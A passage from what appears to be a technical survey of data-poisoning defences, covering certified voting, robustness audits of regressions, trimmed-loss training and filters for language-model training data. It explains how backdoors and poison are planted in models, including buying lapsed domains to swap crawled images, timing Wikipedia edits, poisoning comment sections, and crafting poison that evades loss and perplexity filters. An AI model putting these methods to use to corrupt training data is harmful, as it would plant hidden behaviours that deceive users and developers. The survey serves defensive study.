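These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained weights, so one poisoned document in the pretraining data could affect every vote. Covering pretraining in the same way would require training hundreds of models from scratch, each on a small part of the corpus. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting also protects against triggers that an attacker adds to a prompt, if the triggers work only because of poisoned training data.

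Other methods certify a single model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the parameters that training could reach if an attacker changed a few examples in any way. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact certificates for standard training. Mixed-integer programs can take exponential time to solve, so exact certification with them is best suited to small models.

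### Auditing a least-squares fit

An analyst may prefer to keep an ordinary least-squares fit and find out how much it depends on a few rows. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, proposed measuring the largest change in a coefficient from removing any k rows. Checking every set is impractical because 400 rows contain over a billion sets of four, which would take 33 years to check at one second each.

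If D is the set of removed rows, G the set of remaining ones and $r_i$ the residuals of the original fit, the coefficients change by exactly

$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_G=\Big(\sum_{i\in G}x_ix_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in D}r_i\,x_i .$$

The sum on the right is easy to maximise for a single coefficient, but the inverse matrix depends on which rows are missing. Broderick and colleagues approximate it by the inverse for the full dataset. Every row then has a fixed influence score, so the most damaging set is the k rows with the largest scores.

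They applied this to a study of small loans to about 16,500 Mexican households, which had found a statistically insignificant effect of −\$4.55 on business profits per fortnight. Removing one household changed the estimate to +\$0.40, and removing 15 changed it to a statistically significant +\$7.03.

Refitting without the selected rows can prove that a conclusion is fragile. But if the conclusion survives, another set of the same size might still overturn it. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) found that many approximations miss fragility even in least squares. Only a greedy method, which recalculates after each removal, passed all their tests. Such searches have become fast. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) presents one that handles millions of observations on a single processor thread, and warns that an attacker could use the results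 to choose which records to target.

A certificate needs a lower bound on the number of rows whose removal would overturn the conclusion. *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives algorithms for computing such bounds, along with evidence that the running time of any exact method must grow exponentially with the number of features. On Boston housing data, using two features at a time, the algorithms determined the number of rows to within a factor of two for most regressions. Some conclusions held even with half the dataset removed.

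*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) made certificates practical for hundreds of features. The method calculates how removing rows would change the fit if the matrix inverse stayed the same, then bounds the remaining change using inner products between pairs of rows. The result is valid for any dataset, and the running time grows roughly with n² times the number of features. A second version handles categorical features, where removing every row in a category would otherwise make the matrix impossible to invert.

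One example is a study of whether dictatorships exaggerate economic growth, with 3,895 rows and 209 features. The audit took 25 seconds and proved that reversing the conclusion requires removing at least 29 rows. An earlier search had found 110 rows whose removal reverses it. For one regression on cash transfers, the lower and upper bounds were both five, so the minimum is exactly five. For a health insurance study with 23,361 rows, the audit took nine minutes, and the bounds were 77 and 257.

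Azar and colleagues traced much of this fragility to heavy tails and dependence in the data. In the cash-transfer study, many of the influential households had responses five or ten standard deviations above the mean, and a few exceeded 20. In the growth study, the influential rows came from a few countries and years. With the Huber loss instead of least squares, reversing the conclusions required two to six times as many removals in the cash-transfer study and over 50% more in the growth study. Broderick and colleagues had found that trimming extreme responses from the cash-transfer data did not necessarily make the results more stable.

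### Removing rows is different from adding them

In the earlier example with five clean rows near the line y = 2x, removing any one of them changes the least-squares slope by at most 0.03, but adding the planted row at (10, 0) lowered it from 1.98 to −0.30. An audit of clean data therefore provides no protection against rows that an attacker adds later, because the existing rows limit the effect of removal but added rows can have any values.

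The audit is more useful on data that may already contain planted rows. Removing each of the six rows in turn gives slopes between −0.68 and 1.98. If one of the six is planted, the slope from the other five must lie in that range. An audit for k removals gives a range that includes the clean-data slope when up to k rows are planted, because the clean dataset is one of the subsets it checks. This argument fails if the attacker also deleted or overwrote clean rows, because no subset of the remaining data contains them.

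Hammoudeh and Lowd use the same reasoning in a version of voting that accounts for how many deletions each model can withstand, rather than treating a single change as enough to ruin a model. On the diamond data, with overlapping parts, it certified 63% of predictions against 150 deletions, compared with 56% for each of the two versions that also cover insertions.

An audit can reveal that a least-squares fit is vulnerable, but it doesn't make the fit safer. Moitra and Rohatgi add that influential rows differ from outliers, since removing an outlier that contradicts a conclusion strengthens that conclusion. Rubinstein and Hopkins leave to future work audits of the lasso and audits of changes to the data other than removing rows.

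### Voting compared with trimming

Exact LTS limits the error in the whole coefficient vector, while voting limits the error in one prediction at a time. To compare them, suppose there are 10,000 rows with 20 independent standard Gaussian features and Gaussian noise. A new row typically has length about √20 ≈ 4.5, so an attacker who targets it can turn a coefficient error of 0.31σ into a prediction error of 1.4σ. For the vote, the analyst fits a separate least-squares model to each of 201 parts of about 50 rows. The table gives the largest prediction error that planted rows can cause, excluding ordinary sampling error and assuming that LTS trims exactly as many rows as the attacker planted.

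| Planted rows | Exact LTS | Median of 201 models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51σ | 0.10σ |
| 50 | 1.0σ | 0.54σ |
| 100 | 1.4σ | 2.4σ |
| 1,000 | 4.2σ | no limit |

Voting gives a better guarantee than LTS against a few dozen planted rows. An attacker who plants 100 rows can move the median to the most extreme of the 201 predictions, and one who plants 101 can move it anywhere. LTS can tolerate far more poisoning, but only if the clean data meet its assumptions.

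| | Exact LTS | Voting | Removal audit of least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee limits | Error in all coefficients | Change in one prediction | Change in one coefficient |
| Planted rows covered | Up to the trimmed share | Fewer than half the number of models | Depends on the dataset, often below 1% |
| Assumptions about clean data | Light tails, independent noise, enough curvature after removal | None | None |
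| Unknown quantities in the limit | σ | None | None |
| Computation | NP-hard | One training run per part, and every model for each prediction | Seconds to minutes for up to about 23,000 rows |

An unknown poisoning rate is also easier to handle with voting than with LTS, which requires the analyst to choose a trimmed share before fitting. With voting, the analyst must choose the number of parts in advance, but the same sorted predictions then give an interval for every possible number of planted rows.

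## Dropping high-loss examples when training neural networks

Voting can protect a neural network, but it may take hundreds of training runs. Trimming takes much less computation, because training already computes a loss for every example and the program only has to drop the examples with the largest losses. However, the guarantees for trimming were proved for regression, and most of the assumptions they rely on do not hold for neural networks.

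### Iterative trimmed loss minimisation

In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) applied the fit-trim-refit search to deep learning. Their method ranks examples by the model's loss instead of the squared residual and stops after a fixed number of rounds. With networks, they restarted from random weights each round, which makes training less likely to get stuck at a bad local minimum. The idea came from the observation that networks were more accurate on clean examples than on corrupted ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training data).

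Their theorems cover generalised linear models, in which the expected response is a fixed function ω of a linear combination of the features. The attacker may change responses but not features. If ω leaves its input unchanged, the model is ordinary linear regression, and the coefficients after round k satisfy

$$\|\beta_{k+1}-\beta^*\|_2\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\|\beta_k-\beta^*\|_2+c\,\sigma$$

with high probability, apart from a sampling term that shrinks as n grows. The error halves in each round until it is of order σ, the same limit as for TORRENT. The theorem requires a clean share above an unspecified constant, an analyst who keeps fewer examples than are clean, and n at least of order p log p. In simulations with large noise, the error did stop falling as Shen and Sanghavi added rows.

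For other functions, the result depends on the smallest slope a and the largest slope b of ω. Against arbitrary corruptions, the theorem guarantees progress only if b is less than about 1.4 times a. The simulation of this case used slopes of 1 and 1.2. The theorem does not cover logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, because its S-shaped function flattens out, which makes a zero. Awasthi and colleagues later proved bounds for iterative trimming that do cover it, provided the features have light tails. If an attacker changes a share ε of the labels, the error is at most of order ε log(1/ε) for logistic regression and $\varepsilon\exp(\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)})$ for Poisson regression, which models counts. At ε = 1%, these expressions are 0.046 and 0.086, before multiplying by unspecified constants.

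Shen and Sanghavi also trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs after giving some of them wrong labels. With random errors, the wrong label is equally likely to be any other class, while with systematic errors, all the mislabelled photographs of a class get the same wrong label. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled photographs.

| Errors | Clean share | Trained on everything | Trimmed | Trained on clean examples only |
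|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30% | 50% | 65% | 86% |
| Random | 50% | 65% | 83% | 89% |
| Random | 70% | 74% | 88% | 91% |
| Systematic | 60% | 62% | 81% | 90% |
| Systematic | 90% | 87% | 90% | 92% |

Trimming recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the analyst knew almost exactly what share of the examples was clean, and the method kept a share five percentage points smaller. On a small set of handwritten digits with 10% or 30% random errors, trimming didn't help. In a test on unlabelled images, it removed most of the unwanted ones when they made up 30% of the data but failed when they made up 40%.

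The last experiment tested a backdoor, a planted link between a trigger, such as a small mark on an image, and an output the attacker wants. About 250 watermarked training images carried the attacker's label. Without a defence, the network gave that label to 96% to 98% of watermarked test images. Shen and Sanghavi then ran four rounds with shortened training and a fifth with full training, dropping 2% of the data. The attack's success rate fell to between 0.1% and 1.3%, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed near 90%. The defence performed poorly without the shortened rounds. The attack came from earlier work and was not designed to evade a loss filter.

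### What the regression proofs relied on

The error guarantees for trimmed regression bound the distance from the fitted coefficients to β\*. A neural network has no unique β\*, because the units in a hidden layer of 100 can be reordered in about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways without changing the function the network computes. Shen and Sanghavi suggest applying their theorem to only the last layer, with the earlier layers fixed. This restores a single β\*, but in ordinary training the poisoned data also affect the earlier layers.

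A proof could compare losses instead of weights, as TRIM's theorem does. That theorem's argument doesn't need a linear model, so it would also apply to a network that exactly minimised the trimmed loss. But nobody can find that minimum in practice, and the bound would again cover only the clean examples that the network keeps.

The regression proofs also needed the loss to stay curved after rows were removed, so that the coefficients could not move far without changing predictions on the remaining clean rows. But a network with far more weights than examples can often change its output on an unusual input while barely changing its predictions on the clean training data, and backdoors exploit this.

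Trimming can keep poisoned rows if the model fits them exactly. Suppose 95 clean rows follow y = x with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and x is evenly spaced from −1 to 1. A second feature, the trigger, is 0 in all of them. An attacker plants five rows with x = 0, a trigger of 1 and a response of 10. Least squares gives the trigger a coefficient of 10 and fits the planted rows exactly. The slope on x is the same as without the planted rows, so tests on clean data do not detect the attack. An analyst who trims the five largest residuals discards five clean rows. Exact least trimmed squares (LTS) also keeps every planted row, because those rows add nothing to its loss.

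The planted rows in this example require a coefficient that the clean data never use. A network that can fit every training example, however, has a loss near zero on all of them, clean or planted. The poisoned fit therefore already nearly minimises the trimmed loss, whichever examples the analyst drops, and ranking by loss no longer separates clean examples from planted ones.

### Why the timing of the filter matters

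Losses can still help identify the planted rows before training is complete. Suppose the two coefficients in the example start at zero and follow the gradient of half the average squared loss. The slope approaches its final value at a rate of 0.32 per unit of training time, but the trigger coefficient does so at a rate of only 0.05, since just five rows in 100 contain the trigger. At time 10, the planted rows still have residuals of 6.1, while the clean rows are off by at most 0.04, apart from noise. At time 200, the planted residuals are only 0.0005. Trimming therefore removes the planted rows at time 10 but removes clean rows at time 200.

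A stronger trigger makes the model fit the planted rows first. If the trigger's value in those rows is 10 instead of 1, the gap in its coefficient shrinks at a rate of 5. By time 1 the planted rows have residuals of 0.07, while the fit is still off by 0.7 at x = ±1, so there is almost no period in which dropping high-loss rows helps.

Neural networks can learn poisoned examples either faster or more slowly than clean ones. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. The average loss fell faster on the backdoor examples than on the clean ones in every case, and for six attacks the backdoor loss was almost zero after two epochs. They attribute Shen and Sanghavi's opposite finding to the simple kind of backdoor used in that study. The small share of poisoned examples there, about 0.5%, may also have contributed, because Li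 and colleagues found that the backdoor loss falls faster as the share rises. *BackdoorBench* (2024) also reports that networks usually learn poisoned examples faster, with exceptions for the same simple attack.

Dropping high-loss examples does harm when the network learns a backdoor quickly. If 10% of the data are poisoned and all the poisoned examples have low loss, removing the 20% of the data with the highest loss raises the poisoned share to 12.5%.

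Dropping low-loss examples instead can miss some of the poison. Li and colleagues point out that some backdoor examples keep a high loss even when the average is low, and that several attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 examples. After about 20 epochs, many clean examples also have low losses. Their method therefore pushes an example's loss back up whenever it falls below 0.5 during early training, so that only the most quickly learned examples stay below that level. It then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest losses and trains the network to unlearn them. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) also treats low loss as the sign of poison, but narrows the selection over several rounds because some benign examples have equally low losses.

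### Attackers who expect a filter

All of these patterns come from attacks that were not designed to evade the defence. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks designed to pass five kinds of anomaly detector, one of which trained a model on the whole dataset and discarded the examples with the highest loss. Each detector removed 5% of the training data, and the attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The attacks raised the test error of a linear classifier from 3% to 24% on spam detection and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

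Koh and colleagues stress that poisoned points need not have high loss under the model trained on them. If the planted points are consistent with each other, fitting them lowers the model's total loss, much as the flat line in the TRIM example fitted the 25 identical planted rows. The loss filter did reduce the damage on the spam data by a few percentage points, and one of the attacks barely affected a classifier for two easily separated digits.

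The attacker in these experiments had large advantages because it knew the training procedure, the clean data and the test set. The older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried were not planned with this knowledge, and the detectors stopped them.

### Filters for language-model data

A language model's loss on a text measures how low a probability the model assigns to each successive token. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), removing the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss and retraining reduced the misclassifications the attacker sought to 35.2% and lowered validation accuracy by 3.0%. The result depended heavily on when the researchers measured the loss, because every example has a high loss after too little training.

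A loss filter may miss some kinds of poison. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) studied poison that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic. When such examples made up 2% of the training data, Llama 3.1-8B refused about 72% of questions on the topic, and the attack evaded a detection method called LLM state forensics. Al Mamun and colleagues argue that making an aligned model refuse takes smaller changes than teaching it a new behaviour. If so, such examples may also be hard to identify by their loss.

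Perplexity filters score text by its perplexity under a separate reference model, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes discarding perplexity outliers as a representative way to clean web text for pretraining. The reference model doesn't change as the new model trains, which removes the timing problem, but the filter works only if the poisoned text has unusual perplexity. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased training responses had an average perplexity of 7.8 (corresponding to a loss of 2.05), compared with 14.1 (a loss of 2.65) for benign ones. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would mostly discard clean responses there.

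A filter can discard many clean examples even when it catches every poisoned one. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a defence for Hindi text, flags sentences above the 95th percentile of perplexity in a clean sample, so it flags about 5% of clean sentences by design. Among 10,000 sentences with 1% poison, it would flag about 495 clean sentences and at most 100 poisoned ones. If an attack needs only a few hundred documents in a huge corpus, nearly everything such a filter removes is clean.

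Other detectors have given equally mixed results. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a text-quality classifier rated all the poisoned pretraining samples as low quality, but the attackers had not tried to disguise them. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 benign ones. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary training data for the task.

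Gradients have worked better than losses in at least one setting. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computes the matrix of gradients of each example's loss with respect to the weights of the model's output layer. The matrix's singular values show whether the example pushes the weights mainly in one direction or in many. Poisoned examples pushed in more directions, which the researchers attribute to these examples training the model both to preserve normal answers and to learn the trigger. The filter scores each example by how even its 16 largest singular values are, and places the cutoff in the gap between the low and high scores.

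With 10% poison in four question-answering datasets, the filter caught every poisoned example and reduced the success of all four attacks to zero. Its reported scores imply that it also discarded 8% to 10% of the clean examples in one dataset and under 1% in the other three. With no poison, it discarded 10.6% of that same dataset and at most 0.6% of each of the others.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the score and the cutoff rule and who diluted the poison with ordinary material, and the filter still caught all the poison. However, every attack in the study added the same malicious link to the model's answers, and the researchers attribute the distinctive gradients to that link. They did not test an attacker who optimises the poison directly against the score, and they limit their claim of robustness accordingly.

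In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poison with no visible payload. The training answers came from a model with a hidden preference, for example for Ronald Reagan, but contained no recognisable reference to it. A language-model judge given no description of the attack flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples, against 7.8% of a clean dataset. A judge given a full description flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The same kinds of filter caught every example of a cruder backdoor.

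This failure is partly due to how Draganov and colleagues built the dataset. They had already explained the attack to the same judge model and discarded any answer in which it detected the preference. That doesn't explain why the attack still worked after paraphrasing. When another model had rewritten every answer, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 60% of its replies to questions about favourites, compared with 80% when the researchers had only removed a random tenth of the data. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped the attack for one of the four preferences they tested.

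None of the 11 defences used loss or perplexity. In the main experiments, the attacker supplied the entire fine-tuning dataset. In a separate test, the strength of the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples in the data rather than their number. Someone who controls only a few pages of a large corpus would therefore be much less able to use this attack.

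## Poisoning a web crawl, and which statistical assumptions it breaks

The guarantees for trimming and voting assume that an attacker can get rows into the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) checked whether an outsider with little money could do this to a dataset collected from the open web.

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Whoever owns the domain at the time of download controls what the user receives. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them, so a buyer can replace a harmless image with a malicious one even when the list is years old. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. The table shows what share of each list pointed to lapsed domains, and what share a buyer could control for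 \$1,000.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On lapsed domains | Buyable for \$1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
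| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M cost about \$60 a year. Older lists are generally more exposed, but new ones aren't safe either. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and the domains hosting 0.1% of its images were already for sale on the day of its release.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because training sets use periodic snapshots. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. The copying times were predictable, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have altered the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles, if rate limits and bans didn't stop the edits. The median across the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they found no signs of a past domain-buying attack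 when they searched two of the image datasets.

Both weaknesses have a fix. The publisher of a list can attach a cryptographic hash to each image so that the downloader rejects any image that has changed. Six of the datasets now include these hashes. The check also discards many usable images, because harmless changes fail it too. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. For Wikipedia, copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from a randomly timed edit. Holding the snapshot back for a day would let moderators catch about 90% of the vandalism they eventually revert, compared with 50% after five minutes.

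Neither fix works for Common Crawl, the public web archive that most open language-model corpora come from, because it has no trusted originals to compare pages with and no moderators.

### Measurements and incidents since 2025

Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus, so an attack on 6.5% of its articles would reach about one document in 23,000. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined a broader route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. They replaced the comments with poison in offline copies of such pages and ran the copies through an open data pipeline. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the later filters. Multiplying the percentages from these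 three steps gives 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3.

That figure is for an attacker who meets no spam protection and posts on every page that has comments. A planted comment averaged only 37.5 words, so the poisoned share of the text would be far below 0.13%. Advertisements also place outsiders' words on other people's pages, but they were harmless here because the crawler's stored text doesn't include their content. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or filtering them separately from the main text.

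Some people now try to poison crawls openly. In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began asking site owners to hide links to faulty code in their pages for AI crawlers to collect. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that neither the project's uptake nor AI companies' ability to filter out the material was known. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reported that a Reddit group devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers by August and had once got a false report of Donald Trump's death into an AI search summary. A search summary can draw on pages retrieved when the question is asked, so this case is not evidence that the group had altered a trained model.

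TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reports that the security firm Infoblox counted about 65,000 re-registrations of lapsed domains a day in the first half of 2026, and that one group controls more than 10,000 such domains. The article is about malware and scams, but whoever re-registers a domain also controls what a crawler finds there.

### The attacker's choice of rows is already covered

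Attackers on the web choose pages deliberately and can look for cheap domains, thinly moderated articles or open comment forms. The theory allows for this, because ε-corruption permits any choice of rows. But the error bounds for exact LTS also assume that the clean rows are independent and Gaussian and all follow one linear model, and that the analyst knows an upper bound on the corrupted share.

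### Copies shrink the sample

Web pages are not independent draws, because the same text can appear many times. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, started from 786 million documents extracted from many crawls. Only 111 million of the texts were distinct, so each appeared seven times on average.

The earlier example with ten copies of each row extends to any number of copies. If n rows consist of n/c distinct rows, each copied c times with the same noise, their average noise is

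$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n/c}c\,e_j,\qquad\text{with variance}\qquad\frac{1}{n^2}\cdot\frac nc\cdot c^2\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{n/c}.$$

The sample is therefore equivalent to only n/c independent rows, so the sampling error is √c times what the formula for n rows gives, or about 2.6 times when c = 7.

The part of the error bound due to poisoning doesn't change in this case, because the noisiest 1% of rows hold the same fraction of the squared noise whether each value occurs once or seven times. Copying on this scale would do little harm if every row were copied equally often, since 111 million rows are still plenty for a model with few features.

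Uneven copying is worse. If the j-th distinct row occurs $c_j$ times, the effective sample is

$$\frac{n^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}.$$

If a crawl has 1,000 rows, of which 500 are unique and 500 are copies of a single page, it contains 501 distinct texts but has an effective sample size of about four. A trimmed fit will also tend to keep or drop all the copies together, so a clean page that a template repeats thousands of times can affect the fit like a coordinated attack.

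Pages that are similar but not identical have a milder effect. If pages come in clusters of c and the noise of any two pages in a cluster has correlation ρ, the effective sample size is n/(1 + (c − 1)ρ). When each cluster is a hundred pages built on one template, a correlation of 0.1 still reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about 11.

Deduplication is the usual remedy. *Dolma* (2024) attributes copies to repeated crawls of the same address, news articles published in several papers, and standard text such as bylines. For the corpus behind *Olmo 3* (2025), deleting exact copies removed 66% of documents, leaving 12.7 billion, and deleting near-copies reduced that to 9.8 billion. In an audit of another corpus, *CMASS* (2026) found that the largest groups of identical documents were mostly extraction failures and website boilerplate. Nearly 20% of the shortest documents had an exact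 copy, compared with 0.3% of the longest.

An analyst would need to measure copying to correct for it, because no standard value of c would fit every collection. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) applied the same deduplication recipe to two collections from one crawler, and the recipe removed 22.4% of the Armenian documents but only 0.9% of the Russian ones.

Removing copies can also raise the poisoned share. Suppose 1% of the 786 million German documents were planted and no two planted texts were alike. All 7.9 million would survive deduplication, and they would make up 7.1% of the remaining 111 million. A defender who had planned for 1% would trim far too little. Deduplication catches an attacker who publishes the same page many times, but not one who leaves the same comment on many pages. In the experiments of Graf and colleagues, a filter for duplicate documents had no effect on how much poison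 survived.

### Theory for dependent rows

Statisticians have extended LTS to dependent data, mainly for time series. Pavel Čížek's *Least Trimmed Squares in Nonlinear Regression under Dependence* covers dependent rows and nonlinear regression functions. Its results, like Berenguer-Rico and Nielsen's theorem for time-series models, concern the limit as the sample size n grows, so they give no error bound at a particular n.

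The usual condition in this theory is mixing, which means that observations become nearly independent as the time between them grows. Dependence makes the effective sample smaller. For example, if each noise term has correlation 0.5 with the one before it and the correlation halves with each further step, the average of n terms is about as accurate as the average of n/3 independent ones. *On Empirical Risk Minimization with Dependent and Heavy-Tailed Data* (2021) is part of a line of work that gives error bounds under such conditions for models trained in the ordinary way, but its bounds do not cover data altered by an adversary.

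Mixing suits daily temperatures better than web pages, because web pages have no natural order in which dependence fades. Grouping pages by website doesn't solve the problem either. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of an open corpus for long passages shared with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They matched 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total, and only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news domain. The rest came from other sites, and an analyst who treated sites as independent would count them as separate evidence.

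An attacker can create dependence between rows even when the clean rows are independent. Analysts often split a dataset in two, compute a first estimate on one half and refine it on the other, because independent halves simplify the proof. An adversary who sees the whole dataset can coordinate the planted rows across both halves. Pensia and colleagues prove a bound for their refinement step that still holds in this case, but its sampling term is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{\log(pn)}$. With 20 features and 10,000 rows, the term rises from 0.045σ to 0.16σ, ignoring constants.

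### A minority source can look like an attack

Suppose 900 rows from one source lie exactly on the line y = x, and 100 from another lie exactly on y = −x. Neither source is poisoned. If the analyst trims 10% of the rows, exact LTS discards all 100 rows from the smaller source and returns a slope of 1 with zero loss. Least squares on all the rows would give a slope of 0.8 if both sources have the same spread of x. That line also fits the smaller source poorly, but its mean squared error there is 19% lower than that of the trimmed fit.

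No algorithm could detect the mistake from the data alone, because an attacker could have planted the same 100 rows, and then a slope of 1 would be the right answer. The guarantee for LTS still holds for the 900 rows, but a single β\* no longer describes all the clean data. Whether the other 100 rows are contamination or a population worth serving depends on the model's purpose.

Sources of this size are common in smaller languages. One news site supplies 17.0% of the documents in the Armenian corpus. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) traced state media through FineWeb, a widely used family of corpora built from Common Crawl, and found that state outlets supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones. Some of these outlets are editorially independent, and some publish what a government tells them to.

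The mix also changes over time, so crawls from different years are not draws from the same distribution. Among English pages from state media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification of outlets to every year, but the 2022 classification gives a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. The steep rise at the end of the period came mostly from independent publishers blocking crawlers, and the shift did not require anyone to plant pages. State media remained a small part of the English web, at 0.19% of pages in 2025.

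### Attackers gain sites, and sites differ in size

The analyst needs an upper limit on ε to use a trimmed fit. In the Armenian corpus, an attacker who took over the largest news site would control 17% of the documents, while one who bought a thousand abandoned blogs might control almost none. The number of sites an attacker can control is therefore of little use for bounding ε unless the analyst also knows which sites they are.

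Assuming that attackers control a fixed percentage of pretraining data can also overstate the threat. The AI company Anthropic calls this unrealistic because larger models train on more data, so the assumed amount of poison soon exceeds what is likely to exist. Trimming 1% of ten billion documents to catch a few hundred poisoned ones would discard 100 million documents.

The share of poisoned documents can be low overall but much higher on a particular topic. Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents overall to state-coordinated text, but between 3% and 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. If a model's answers about a leader depend mainly on documents about that leader, the relevant ε is the share among those documents.

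A more natural limit is on the number of corrupted sources. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, analyse N sources with b rows each, where an adversary may rewrite everything in a share ε of the sources, for any ε below one half. Their method measures the distance between two sources as the largest difference in average loss that any model in the chosen class shows between them. It trusts a source that is close to at least half of the others, then trains on all the trusted sources together. If the corrupted sources are fixed in advance, the expected loss exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most

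$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)Nb}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt b}\right)$$

for common model classes, where the tilde means that the expression omits logarithmic factors as well as constants. The method does not need to know ε.

The second term shrinks as each source contributes more rows, unlike the error from a fixed share of corrupted rows. For example, suppose the analyst estimates a mean by taking the median of the source means. The mean of b clean rows varies across sources with a standard deviation of σ/√b, so an attacker who controls 10% of the sources can shift the median by at most 0.14σ/√b in large samples, or 0.014σ when each source has 100 rows. An attacker who controls 10% of the individual rows could shift the median of the pooled data by 0.14σ.

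The analyst needs to know which source each row came from. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that for any method applied to the merged sources, there are cases in which the excess error is above ε/(8(1 − ε)) with a probability of more than 5%, regardless of the number of rows. At ε = 10% that is 1.4 percentage points of classification error. They also proved a lower bound of order ε/b for any method, so adding more sources of the same length doesn't remove the attacker's influence either. If the attacker can inspect all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt, the factor ε in the second term of the upper bound becomes $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, though they suspect that this is an artifact of their proof.

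This result requires the clean sources to all be i.i.d. samples from the same distribution, a strong assumption that websites do not meet. If the true means of the clean sites vary with a standard deviation of half σ, an attacker can shift the median by about 0.07σ however many pages each site has, because a corrupted site can look like part of the normal variation between honest sites. Konstantinov and colleagues cite an earlier result for sources that share a labelling rule but have different inputs. In that setting, a learner can find a good model for each source, but no single model can be learned robustly for all of them. Their own analysis also does not account for computation time, and searching every possible model for the largest difference in loss is infeasible for a large neural network.

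Voting defenses can use information about sources with fewer assumptions. Under Levine and Feizi's scheme with 500 models, an attacker who owns a site with 1,000 different pages would get pages into the training data of about 430 models, more than enough to control the vote. If the scheme hashed the domain name instead of each page's contents, all 1,000 pages would go to one model, and the certificate would count corrupted domains instead of pages. The models' shares of the data would be uneven, however, and the model that received the largest Armenian news site would train on at least 17% of the corpus. If an attacker posted comments on other people's pages, each domain hosting them would also count as corrupted.

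Domains are cheap, which is a problem for any defence that counts them. *PermaFrost-Attack* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary who spreads tiny amounts of poison over many websites created for the purpose. Such an attacker may control a negligible share of the pages but a much larger share of the domains.

### When the true relationship is not linear

When the true relationship is curved, a trimmed linear fit can discard clean rows as if they were contaminated. Let x take the 100 values 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1, with y = 0 up to x = 0.9 and y = 10(x − 0.9) beyond it, with no noise and no attacker. With 10% trimming, exact LTS fits a flat line perfectly to the first 90 rows and drops the other 10, which are all the rows where the response rises. It then predicts 0 at x = 1, where the true value is 1.

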